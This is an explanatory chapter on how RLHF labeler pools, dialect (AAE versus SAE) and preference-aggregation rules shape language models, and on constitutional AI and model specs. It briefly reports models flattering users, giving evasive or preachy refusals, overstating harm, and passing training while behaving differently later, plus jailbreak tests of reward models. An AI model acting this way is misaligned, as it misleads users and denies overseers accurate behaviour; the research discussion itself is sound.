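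Such a filter may still favour fluent writers of SAE. A reader who mistakes dialect for error would probably find the same conversation less sophisticated in AAE, and workers who want to keep a job have good reason to write the way their employer does. This is an inference that Bai and colleagues did not test, and neither company's survey asked which dialects the labelers spoke. The filter would also have let through AAE speakers who write SAE at work, as many do, and they could have understood a prompt in AAE. OpenAI's labelers in Manila or Dhaka may have learned their English mostly from schoolbooks and had little contact with AAE, but nobody has measured that either.

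### An argument for "human values"

One of Bai and colleagues' lists of results has a heading that begins "Alignment with Human Values". Ouyang and colleagues avoid the claim. Neither paper argues for it at length, but someone who wanted to defend it would need something like the following premises:

1. A labeler's choice between two answers shows what that labeler values.
2. The labelers' values are a fair sample of people's values in general.
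3. People agree enough for one model to reflect the values of all of them.
4. The values in the finished model come from the labelers' choices and from nowhere else.

All four are partly true, and the evidence against them varies a good deal in strength.

### Do choices show what labelers value?

OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other far more often than chance would produce, so they were clearly responding to something in the answers. They may have chosen the answers they preferred or, because they were being paid, the ones they thought OpenAI wanted. These motives are hard to tell apart because OpenAI screened for labelers who already agreed with the company.

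Anthropic gave its labelers more freedom, though less than "as they see fit" suggests. The detailed instructions for the helpfulness task told them that the AI should always be polite and friendly and should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour. Researchers also discussed difficult cases with the select workers on Slack and suggested things to try, such as having the model rewrite a Reddit post "in the style of a more sophisticated and professional New York Times article". This suggestion gives some idea of what the researchers meant by sophistication, though such a request doesn't teach a model that the style is better in general.

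Even so, Anthropic's researchers and workers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, so the workers were evidently not just reproducing the researchers' judgments. Some of the disagreement was probably carelessness or chance. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though it was trained on the workers' choices. Pooling many choices seems to have removed some of this noise and left a pattern of preferences that the researchers partly shared.

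The first premise therefore holds reasonably well if "values" includes what people think is appropriate in a job like this one, but less well if it means only convictions that labelers would defend outside work.

### Are labelers like everyone else?

The best evidence in favour is that the new labelers OpenAI hired to evaluate InstructGPT liked it about as much as the training labelers did. The new labelers had not taken the screening test, which suggests the test does not explain the result. They also agreed with each other slightly more often (77%) than the training labelers did (73%).

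But OpenAI found these labelers through the same vendors. They had presumably joined the same platforms to do the same sort of work, and they had an easy comparison to make, between a model that follows instructions and one that often doesn't. People who agree on that could still disagree about which jokes are offensive. Bai and colleagues give a small example of how labelers' circumstances may affect a model. When they asked their model whether two men should be allowed to marry, it cited US law and US public opinion, probably, they thought, because US-based workers had trained it in English.

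The first large comparison with public opinion concerned models that are now several generations old. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They read off the probability that each model gave to each answer, and compared this distribution with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it. For a question with N ordered answers, the similarity of two distributions is

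similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement along the scale that turns one distribution into the other. Suppose that everyone polled chose "a great deal", the first of four answers. A model that always chose the second answer would score 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and one that always chose the last would score 0.

Each of the nine models was less similar to the public as a whole than any of the 60 groups was. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Models trained on human feedback matched the public less closely than models with only pretraining. The table gives scores for two OpenAI models, the pretrained davinci and the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003.

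| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

Similarity fell for every group here, but it fell least for liberals and people with high incomes, so the order by income reversed. The gap between rich and poor in the last column is only 0.016, far smaller than the overall drop. That drop probably has more to do with the newer model's confidence than with its politics. The model usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, including approval of Joe Biden, whereas real groups are divided. This fits the tendency of RLHF to make slight preferences much stronger.

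The shift in OpenAI's models toward the views of well-off liberals does not establish that the labelers were well-off liberals. Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to OpenAI's models resemble the InstructGPT labelers in education and age, and that all the models reflected people over 65 poorly, an age group missing from OpenAI's labeler survey. But they warn that the labeler pool can't be inferred this way, because OpenAI's production data and workers are not public. Most of the surveyed InstructGPT labelers were not American, so their place on an American political scale is unknown, and the researchers' instructions could also have caused the shift. AI21's feedback-trained model showed no such shift. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model writes in conversation.

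*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct test of whether it matters who supplies the feedback. The researchers collected the data in late 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Participants talked to 21 models about subjects they chose, and were encouraged to raise values and controversies. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated the replies from 1 to 100. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good.

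Kirk and colleagues then considered what would happen if a small panel chose one model for everybody. They drew panels at random from the American sample, let each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited different groups in the population. Larger panels made better choices. Panels of 100 men did worse for the population than mixed panels of 100. Panels of 100 white people seemed to do slightly better than representative panels for the population as a whole, but people who were not white were worse off. An evaluation that reports only an overall win rate would show the white panels' choices as an improvement, because an average can rise even when a minority is worse off.

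The experiment selected among finished models without training any, so it doesn't show how much a different labeler pool would change a model during RLHF. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers and still disproportionately white, Western and educated, so a sample with more people unlike the usual labelers could well show larger differences.

### How much do people agree?

PRISM's participants agreed closely on the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. When Kirk and colleagues asked them how important it was that a model reflect their own values, the average was 54 and the answers were spread widely across the scale. Almost any pool of labelers could therefore teach a model to be fluent, but harmlessness is likely to depend more on who is in the pool.

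No model in PRISM came close to pleasing everyone. The most popular one in the American sample was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time, usually against just three alternatives. Rankings also varied by region. Mistral-7b, for instance, ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall. Some of this variation is due to chance, because even random samples of 100 people gave quite different rankings.

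Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied disagreement with ten times as many people. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 participants in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60 and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers prepared two answers that took opposite sides on some value and a third that was balanced. The fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

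Most of the prompts concerned two contrasts that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel had found in worldwide surveys: religion and tradition versus secular reasoning, and economic and physical security ("survival") versus individual autonomy ("self-expression"). The researchers scored every choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 on the relevant contrast and averaged each person's scores. In all five countries people clustered around the balanced middle, with substantial numbers in every corner. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their scores fell in the secular and self-expressive corner, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. The models leaned this way less in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some shifted towards tradition and security.

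The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much more people vary than models do. A person's score on one of the contrasts came from perhaps seven choices, so chance alone would spread people's scores out, whereas each model answered every prompt 20 times. People also chose among prepared answers, while the models wrote their own, which GPT-4o judged. But chance can't explain why nearly all the models lean the same way when people, on average, do not. The third premise fails for values of this kind, so it matters how developers combine conflicting choices into one score.

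### What the models contribute

The uniformity matters for training because labelers choose among answers that models have written. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a person close to them has died. Some users might want an answer that appeals to faith, and others a secular one. If every answer is secular, a devout labeler has to choose one of those, and the data will record a preference for secular comfort.

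Zhang and colleagues found that when a model generated four answers independently, the usual way to collect preference data, 60–80% of the sets contained no answer that expressed traditional values, or none that expressed survival values. Standard training methods, including DPO, could not learn those preferences from such data. This was true even of PRISM's answers, which came from 21 different models.

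The researchers remedied this by asking a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. All the training methods then did better. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

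None of these studies varied the dialect of the answers, but the same arithmetic applies to dialect. If a model uses an AAE wording once in 20 answers, about 81% of sets of four won't contain it. Labelers can't choose a wording they never see, however many of them speak AAE. The reward model would still score AAE answers, but it would have to extrapolate mostly from comparisons between SAE answers.

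Models also contribute values less visibly, because a reward model starts out as a language model and keeps some of what it learned in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares how reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma rank words connected with different values. The Llama-based models lean towards agency, psychologists' term for achievement and self-assertion, and the Gemma-based models towards communion, which covers warmth and attachment to others. Data from an earlier search of single tokens by Christian and colleagues (2025) show the same pattern.

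To find the source of these leanings, the researchers examined the probabilities that the underlying language models, Llama and Gemma, assign to words. They also treated the difference between the two models as a reward, much as DPO derives a reward from two sets of probabilities. Both methods showed the same leanings before any reward modelling. This refutes the claim that the values in a reward model come only from labelers, though a ranking of single words is little evidence of how strongly the leanings affect whole answers.

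Bai and colleagues had found something similar in a finished assistant, whose gender biases correlated very strongly with those of the language model they had started from. They could not tell whether this was a limit of RLHF or of their data. So if a reward model scored AAE below SAE, the prejudice could have come from its labelers or from the web text used in pretraining, and replacing the labelers might leave much of it in place.

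### Who should decide

Bai and colleagues write that how deployed AI models should behave is not a question for researchers alone. They float the idea of an independent organisation, with ethical, legal and cultural expertise, that would build a high-quality public dataset of preferences and give a wider range of people a say in it. At present, they complain, private companies make these decisions opaquely, under governance that gives power to people with a financial interest. Anthropic is itself a private company, so this is a fairly frank thing for its staff to publish, but the paper goes no further than calling the organisation a speculative possibility. (Public input into written rules is another route, covered later.)

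Ouyang and colleagues doubt that wider participation would be enough, because no system can match everyone's preferences at once. They suggest models that different groups could adapt to their own values. They also suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority, the preferences of labelers from that minority might count for more. For text in AAE, that would mean giving extra weight to labelers who speak it.

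Neither company could have done this with its 2022 data, because both ran their demographic surveys anonymously and could not connect labelers' backgrounds with their choices. Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to avoid that problem by linking every rating to a pseudonymous profile of the rater. The profile covers ethnicity, religion, education, country of birth and proficiency in English, but it has no standard question about dialect.

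## Disagreement among labelers and the single score

RLHF gives each answer a single score, so it has to reconcile labelers' conflicting choices. Labelers would disagree even if they matched the population exactly, and the way training resolves their disagreements can leave a minority's preferences with very little effect on the model.

### Why labelers disagree

Labelers sometimes disagree because one of them is careless and clicks the wrong button or skims a long answer. Sometimes the task is ambiguous, as with Rickford's sentence *She bin married*, which labelers with identical tastes could read in opposite ways. Labelers can also have different norms, as when one finds an answer in dialect friendly and another finds it unprofessional.

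When labelers disagree because some were careless, collecting more labels averages out the errors. Disagreement caused by ambiguity calls for clearer instructions, labelers who know the dialect, or a model that asks what the user meant. None of these remedies settles a disagreement over norms, so somebody has to decide whose norm the model will follow.

Standard training treats all of this as noise. A 60/40 split teaches the reward model a gap of about 0.4 between the two answers' scores, whatever caused the split. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), this assumes that labelers are interchangeable and that their conflicting choices are noisy observations of a common truth. The assumption is a good one when the disagreement comes from carelessness. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell,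 2023) proves that if random disturbances follow the same (reasonably well-behaved) distribution for every answer, the reward model still ranks answers by their average value to people. Norms don't meet that condition, because they make particular answers better for some people and worse for others.

The published agreement rates can't separate these causes. OpenAI's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. We would see that rate if they all agreed on 45% of comparisons and chose at random on the rest, or if they were split into two camps, with 84% and 16% of the labelers, that made opposite choices every time. The first situation is fairly harmless, but in the second a sixth of the labelers would get a model they disagree with about everything.

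Ouyang and colleagues point out that labeling examples several times would help find disagreements among labelers. Most of their comparisons had only one labeler, so the training data usually can't show whether a second would have chosen differently.

Anthropic's figure of about 63% measures agreement between researchers and labelers, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's. Bai and colleagues also let labelers indicate how much better one answer was than the other. They dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

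### How pooling can outvote a minority

Suppose that 85% of labelers belong to a group that prefers answer P to answer Q with probability 0.6. The other 15% prefer Q with probability 0.95, so they choose P only 5% of the time. In the pooled data, P wins

0.85 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.5175

or 51.75% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it higher by about 0.07. If β is 0.1 and the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the ideal policy gives P 67% of the time.

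The majority barely cares, though, and the minority apparently cares a lot. In the Bradley-Terry model, the strength of a preference is the gap in score that would produce it, which is the logarithm of the odds. Averaging these strengths over all the labelers gives

0.85 × ln(0.60/0.40) + 0.15 × ln(0.05/0.95) = −0.097

which favours Q. So the same labelers favour P if we count choices and Q if we average strengths.

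When the team is small, the result also depends heavily on who happens to be on it. If 40 labelers each judge the same number of comparisons, P wins when six or seven of them belong to the minority, and Q wins when eight do.

Some developers make the effect stronger by recording only the majority's choice for each comparison, a practice Halpern and colleagues report in many prominent projects. If a developer polled everyone in this example and recorded only the majority's choice, P would win every time, and the reward model would be trained as if the 51.75% majority were unanimous.

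### Whether strengths can be compared

Averaging strengths assumes that one unit of preference means the same for everybody. The usual objection is that nobody can observe whether it does. A person who picks Q 95 times in 100 may care deeply about it, or may have a mild preference that is easy to apply. For example, someone might reliably choose the answer with metric units without minding the other much. The group's 95% could also mean that 19 members in 20 always choose Q and one never does. Taken literally, the formula would then assign them infinite strengths, and one person with a perfectly consistent preference could outweigh everyone whose preferences are less consistent.

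Raters can also exaggerate to shift the average. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, imagine three people rating an answer from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third person reports 0 instead, the average drops from 5 to 4. Taking the median would defeat this tactic, but it would also ignore how far below 6 the honest rating was.

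Counting choices has the advantage of limiting each person's influence, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But their main example shows why ignoring how strongly people feel is also bad. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This saves the majority a little reading and may keep poorer students from finding out how to pay for college. The second effect is clearly larger, even without an exact scale of preference.

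Pooled choices don't contain the information needed to average strengths of preference. If every labeler chose P with probability 0.5175, the pooled data would look the same as in the example above, but the average strength would favour P. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that sees only pooled comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited data.

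### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a labeler's choice but isn't given to the reward model as input, such as the labeler's identity or dialect. They prove that a reward model trained with the pairwise loss combines choices made in different hidden contexts according to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by the share of comparisons it would win against another answer drawn at random. With unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the model's ranking matches the Borda ranking exactly.

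With only two answers, the Borda count simply picks the majority's choice. With three or more, it can differ from other reasonable rules. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Fifteen voters prefer C to A and ten prefer C to B, so C wins 54% of its comparisons, against 52% for B and 43% for A. The Borda count therefore elects C, although only six voters rank it first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, elects A, and ranked pairs elects B. Most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, so whichever option wins, a majority prefers another one.

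The Borda count tends to favour answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. If labelers are divided about AAE in a model's answers but merely content with SAE, the Borda count would favour SAE.

The single score is also sensitive to near-duplicates. If 55 of 100 labelers prefer an answer in SAE to one in AAE, the SAE answer wins. Now suppose there is a second AAE answer that everyone ranks just below the first. The first AAE answer beats the SAE answer for 45 labelers and beats its near-duplicate for all 100, so its average win rate is 72.5%, while the SAE answer's is still 55%. The first AAE answer now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about the original two answers. (Real labelers would often choose between near-duplicates at random,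 which weakens the effect.) Chatbots produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the result can depend on which variants the model generated.

Real reward models only approximate the Borda count, because one network has to score all the answers to all the prompts, and this approximation can cause worse failures. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, a reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even if every labeler agrees on which is better.

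### The argument from social choice

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should use it because RLHF already combines preferences without stating the rule. They do not claim that a perfect rule exists. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. One condition is that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count violates this condition, as the near-duplicate example shows.

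Since every rule gives up something, Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose one deliberately. In one of their proposals, several people rank the same answers, and a stated voting rule combines their rankings before they are used to train the reward model. This requires several times as much labeling per prompt. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work by Ali and colleagues (2026) showing that both the mix of labelers and the way developers handle disagreement can change how the trained model behaves.

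A better rule won't necessarily help a minority. Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score and trains a policy whose answers people prefer to any rival policy's at least half the time. According to Halpern and colleagues, this method has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average welfare when each labeler contributes one comparison. But if P and Q were the only possible answers, the policy would always give P, because a majority prefers it.

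Giving the minority's choices extra weight would help. In the example, counting each one 1.3 times is enough to put Q ahead. But this violates anonymity, the principle in voting theory that swapping two people's ballots should not affect the result. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether that democratic norm should apply to labelers, who are not an electorate and were not chosen to represent anyone. The case for breaking it seems strong for text that mainly affects AAE speakers, in line with Ouyang and colleagues' suggestion about minorities.

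### Modelling each labeler

One remedy is to stop merging the labelers' judgments before training. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Davani and colleagues in which models that predicted each labeler's judgment separately recovered minority views that a majority vote had lost. The developer needs to know which labeler made each choice, but not what group anyone belongs to.

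Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per labeler can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly between strong, opposing preferences. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per labeler are enough to work out what types of labeler there are and how common each type is. Anthropic's most prolific workers must have made far more than two each, so the main extra work would have been recording who made each comparison.

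Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, models each labeler and lets the developer decide, when the system is in use, how much weight each demographic group gets. A developer could require that AAE speakers make up half the jury for any text in AAE. Conitzer and colleagues propose something similar for RLHF, with a reward model that takes a labeler's characteristics as an input. The developer would use it to predict the ratings of a representative sample of the population and then combine those ratings by a stated rule.

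Both versions require knowing the labelers' groups, but not the user's. They also require enough labelers from each group. Only one of Anthropic's surveyed select workers was Black, so any Black jurors in a simulated jury built on their data would have reflected one person's taste. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, add that finer divisions leave fewer people in each group, and that group labels are best used to define and check whom a model represents. It is much less safe to use them to assume that a group has one viewpoint.

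Davani and Gordon studied text labeling, so their work doesn't show how well these methods would work in the reinforcement learning stage. Someone must still combine the separate predictions into one reward.

### Rewards that record disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and its loss when a labeler prefers answer a to answer b is

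loss = −ln Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. A large s means that people's judgments of the answer vary in ways the text doesn't explain. Another version spreads probability over a fixed set of possible scores.

They tested both versions on Bai and colleagues' data, hiding whether each comparison came from the helpfulness task or the harmlessness task. The first version attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the text itself when trained on helpfulness data alone, 77% when trained on harmlessness data alone, and 53% when trained on the two combined. The model had therefore detected that information was missing without being given a label for it.

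The researchers then scored each answer cautiously, using the point below which only 1% of the distribution lies. They tested each reward model on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model trained on both tasks | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
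| Standard single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Accuracy fell by up to two percentage points, and without the caution both new models did worse than the standard one on jailbreaks. The test covered only reward models, so the effect on a trained chatbot could be smaller or larger.

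This method is easy to adopt because it needs no information about groups, or even about which labeler made which choice. But because it is cautious, it protects whoever objects most strongly, whatever their reason. It could protect the 15% who hate answer P, or it could equally suppress answers in AAE because a few labelers can't stand them.

### One reward model for two groups

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove what they call an impossibility result for training with a single reward model. Their theorem sets a minimum for how far the resulting policy falls short of the ideal policy for a given group. This minimum grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive, as its share of the data shrinks and as β gets smaller. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The result is less dramatic than "impossibility" suggests, since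 one policy obviously can't be perfect for people who want different things, and the theorem doesn't show that the shortfall is large in practice.

Their experiments are more informative about size. They had GPT-4 play labelers from two groups with conflicting preferences, then trained reward models and policies on different mixtures of the two groups' labels. The win rates below compare each policy with the model before reinforcement learning, with GPT-4 as the judge.

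| Majority-to-minority ratio | Reward model accuracy, majority | Reward model accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |

At a ratio of only 2:1, the reward model was slightly less accurate than a coin toss for the minority. A developer could easily miss this because overall accuracy, weighted by group size, is about 69% at both 1:1 and 10:1.

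As a remedy, Chakraborty and colleagues start with several reward models. They assign each labeler to the model that best predicts that labeler's choices, retrain each model on its assigned labelers, and repeat until the assignments stop changing. They then train the policy on whichever group's reward is currently lowest, which is called a group-robust or max-min objective. On the same data, the resulting policy had win rates of 57.5% for one group and 60.0% for the other, so the minority gained a lot and the majority lost nothing.

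The tests used only 50 prompts, so chance could move any of these win rates by several points. The groups were also artificial and sharply opposed, which made them easy to find. With real labelers, the method would form groups around whatever divides their choices most, so AAE speakers would get their own reward model only if dialect strongly affected their choices. The method requires a record of which labeler made each choice, but not of which group each labeler belongs to.

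A less obvious drawback is that the method has to decide which group is worst off. Reward scores have no natural zero, so the answer depends on how the developer aligns the two models' scales. This is a harder version of the problem of comparing strengths. A max-min rule also gives a group with baseless complaints the same protection as a group with a serious grievance.

### Adjustable models and the case for one default

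A developer could instead let the model behave differently for different people. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims that researchers often confuse. A model can present the range of views that people hold, follow a perspective it is given (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as the population would. Of the 38 cases they classify from 29 papers, 16 concern steering, 18 concern matching frequencies, and only four concern presenting a range of views. All four deal with a population as a whole, not particular groups within it.

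They also show that a good overall match can be misleading. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' rates will still match the overall rate of 50%.

A steerable model has to be given a perspective or infer one. Inferring it from dialect is risky because it treats everyone who writes in AAE as having the same opinions. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can apply a stereotype when given a group label, so a test has to compare its answers with group members' actual views. Users can avoid the problem by asking for what they want, such as replies in AAE, without disclosing their race, but this puts the burden on them, and anyone who doesn't ask gets the default.

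Personalised models learn from one user's own ratings, so they don't need to know the user's group either. But they need a history with that user, and they may learn to flatter them. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can represent many views across a population while telling each individual only what they already believe. The GPT-4o update showed how easily users' approval can push a model toward flattery.

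These difficulties are part of the case for a single default model. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily, that a government may need one system for all its citizens, and that AI systems with different goals may come into conflict. A single default is also easier to inspect than thousands of personal variants. The case is strongest where an answer could hurt a third party. For example, a bank robber's preferences shouldn't determine whether a chatbot helps plan the robbery.

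The case for a single standard is much weaker for tone and dialect than for serious harm, because one user's choice of tone or dialect has little or no effect on other people. A developer could fix the rules on serious harm and let users adjust the rest. But an option to receive replies in African American English (AAE) wouldn't change how the model interprets and evaluates messages written in AAE, so the default would still matter to people who never change the settings.

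## Written principles and AI judges in place of human labels

Since late 2022, AI companies have moved much of the definition of harm from labelers' intuitions into principles written by developers. A language model judges answers against these principles, and researchers call the resulting preference labels AI feedback. Developers can write a principle instructing the judge to disregard dialect, which they can't do with labelers who have already made their choices. But the judge learned from human text and may have learned the same prejudices.

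### Constitutional AI

Anthropic introduced the method a few months after its first RLHF assistant. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They called their list of principles a constitution, partly to emphasize that every AI system follows some set of principles, even if nobody has written them down.

The first stage starts with an assistant that RLHF has trained only to be helpful. Given a prompt written to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it usually complies. The researchers then tell the same model to identify anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal" in its answer, and then to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. They repeat this four times for each prompt, using one of 16 principles picked at random each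 time. Finally, they fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones so that it stays useful.

In the second stage, this fine-tuned model writes two answers, A and B, to each harmful prompt. Another model, the judge, reads the conversation and a principle, again one of 16, and picks the better answer. One of the principles asks which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The label is the probability p that the judge assigns to A. If gap is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss is

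loss = −p · ln σ(gap) − (1 − p) · ln σ(−gap)

which is lowest when σ(gap) equals p. A judge that gives A a probability of 0.7 therefore has the same effect as 100 labelers of whom 70 chose A. The rest of the training is ordinary RLHF.

People still did a good deal of the work.

| Task | Anthropic's first RLHF assistant | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts to provoke harm | Labelers | People (42,496) and a model (140,335) |
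| Comparing answers for helpfulness | Labelers | Labelers (135,296 comparisons) |
| Comparing answers for harmlessness | Labelers | A model (182,831 comparisons) |
| Deciding what is harmful | Mostly labelers | Researchers, in general terms, and the judge |
| Comparing the finished models | Labelers | Labelers |

About 43% of the comparisons behind the reward model still came from people. A labeler who found African American English (AAE) unprofessional could still mark it as unhelpful, though no longer as harmful.

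### Results on harmlessness and evasiveness

Bai and colleagues first tested whether a language model could judge harm. They wrote 438 pairs of answers and decided which answer in each pair was better, so a high score meant that the model agreed with these Anthropic researchers. Large models did better when they reasoned step by step before choosing, and the best came close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The largest models in the experiment had 52 billion parameters and are now several generations old, so today's judges are presumably much more capable.

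Crowdworkers then compared the finished assistants 8,135 times for harmlessness and 10,274 times for helpfulness. They judged the assistants trained with AI feedback significantly more harmless than the one trained on human harmlessness labels, and not much less helpful. Anthropic's first assistant had often given stock refusals to sensitive questions, but the new ones were "virtually never evasive" and explained their objections.

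This comparison was somewhat unfair to the human labels. For this comparison, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The labelers whose choices trained the older reward model had no such instruction, and Bai and colleagues think those choices probably rewarded evasiveness. They also suspect this is why the human-trained assistant's harmlessness score fell late in training. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have closed much of the gap. So the experiment shows that AI feedback can replace human labels for harm, but not that a model is a better judge than a person.

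Written principles are much easier to change than human labels. In "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", some of the assistants became preachy after too much training and told people who had asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, which seemed to help. With human labels, they would have had to write new instructions and pay for new comparisons.

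The principles left most of the definition of harm to the model. Many of the 16 were alike and referred to harm only in general terms, and using more of them did not raise the harmlessness score of the rewritten answers. A model told to remove "toxic" content has to rely on what it has learned about how people use the word. The model's criticisms were also often wrong or overstated. In one example, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, and by the fourth round the model's criticism was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children.

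### Constitutions and specifications in 2025 and 2026

The principles have since grown into long documents. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes as a move away from training on a simple list. The constitution is over 35,000 tokens long, according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026). It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons, but most of the text explains values and reasons. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and writes that Claude is the primary audience. Some specialised models do not fully fit the constitution.

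Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Claude uses its constitution to write synthetic training data, including text that helps the model learn and understand the constitution. Anthropic also uses the constitution to rank answers during training, as Azar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. Ranking answers by written principles is the second stage of the 2022 method, or close to it.

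OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024 and last revised in August 2026. The October version of the *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the rules at the top, which cover matters such as weapons and child abuse. Developers and users can override most of the others, and even an unspoken cue such as a user's tone can override the lowest level, called guidelines. This roughly matches the division suggested earlier for a single default model.

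OpenAI doesn't expect more intelligent models to make a document like its Model Spec unnecessary. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but can't settle which values should take priority when they conflict. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would make those decisions itself and people would have nothing specific to dispute.

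OpenAI teaches the rules partly through deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety policy before it answers. OpenAI says that the technique helps but isn't a complete solution. A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. Training also lags behind revisions of the document and can't cover every case. This last problem is important for users who write in AAE, because if nearly all the training examples for a rule are in SAE, only testing can show whether the model applies the rule the same way to AAE.

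### What human feedback still does

Human preferences still influence these models, but outsiders can't tell how much. OpenAI leaves training methods out of the Model Spec because, it says, they may change even when the intended behaviour doesn't. It adds that different kinds of behaviour, such as safety limits and personality, often need different techniques. Azar mentions ranking but doesn't say how many rankings people still make at Anthropic.

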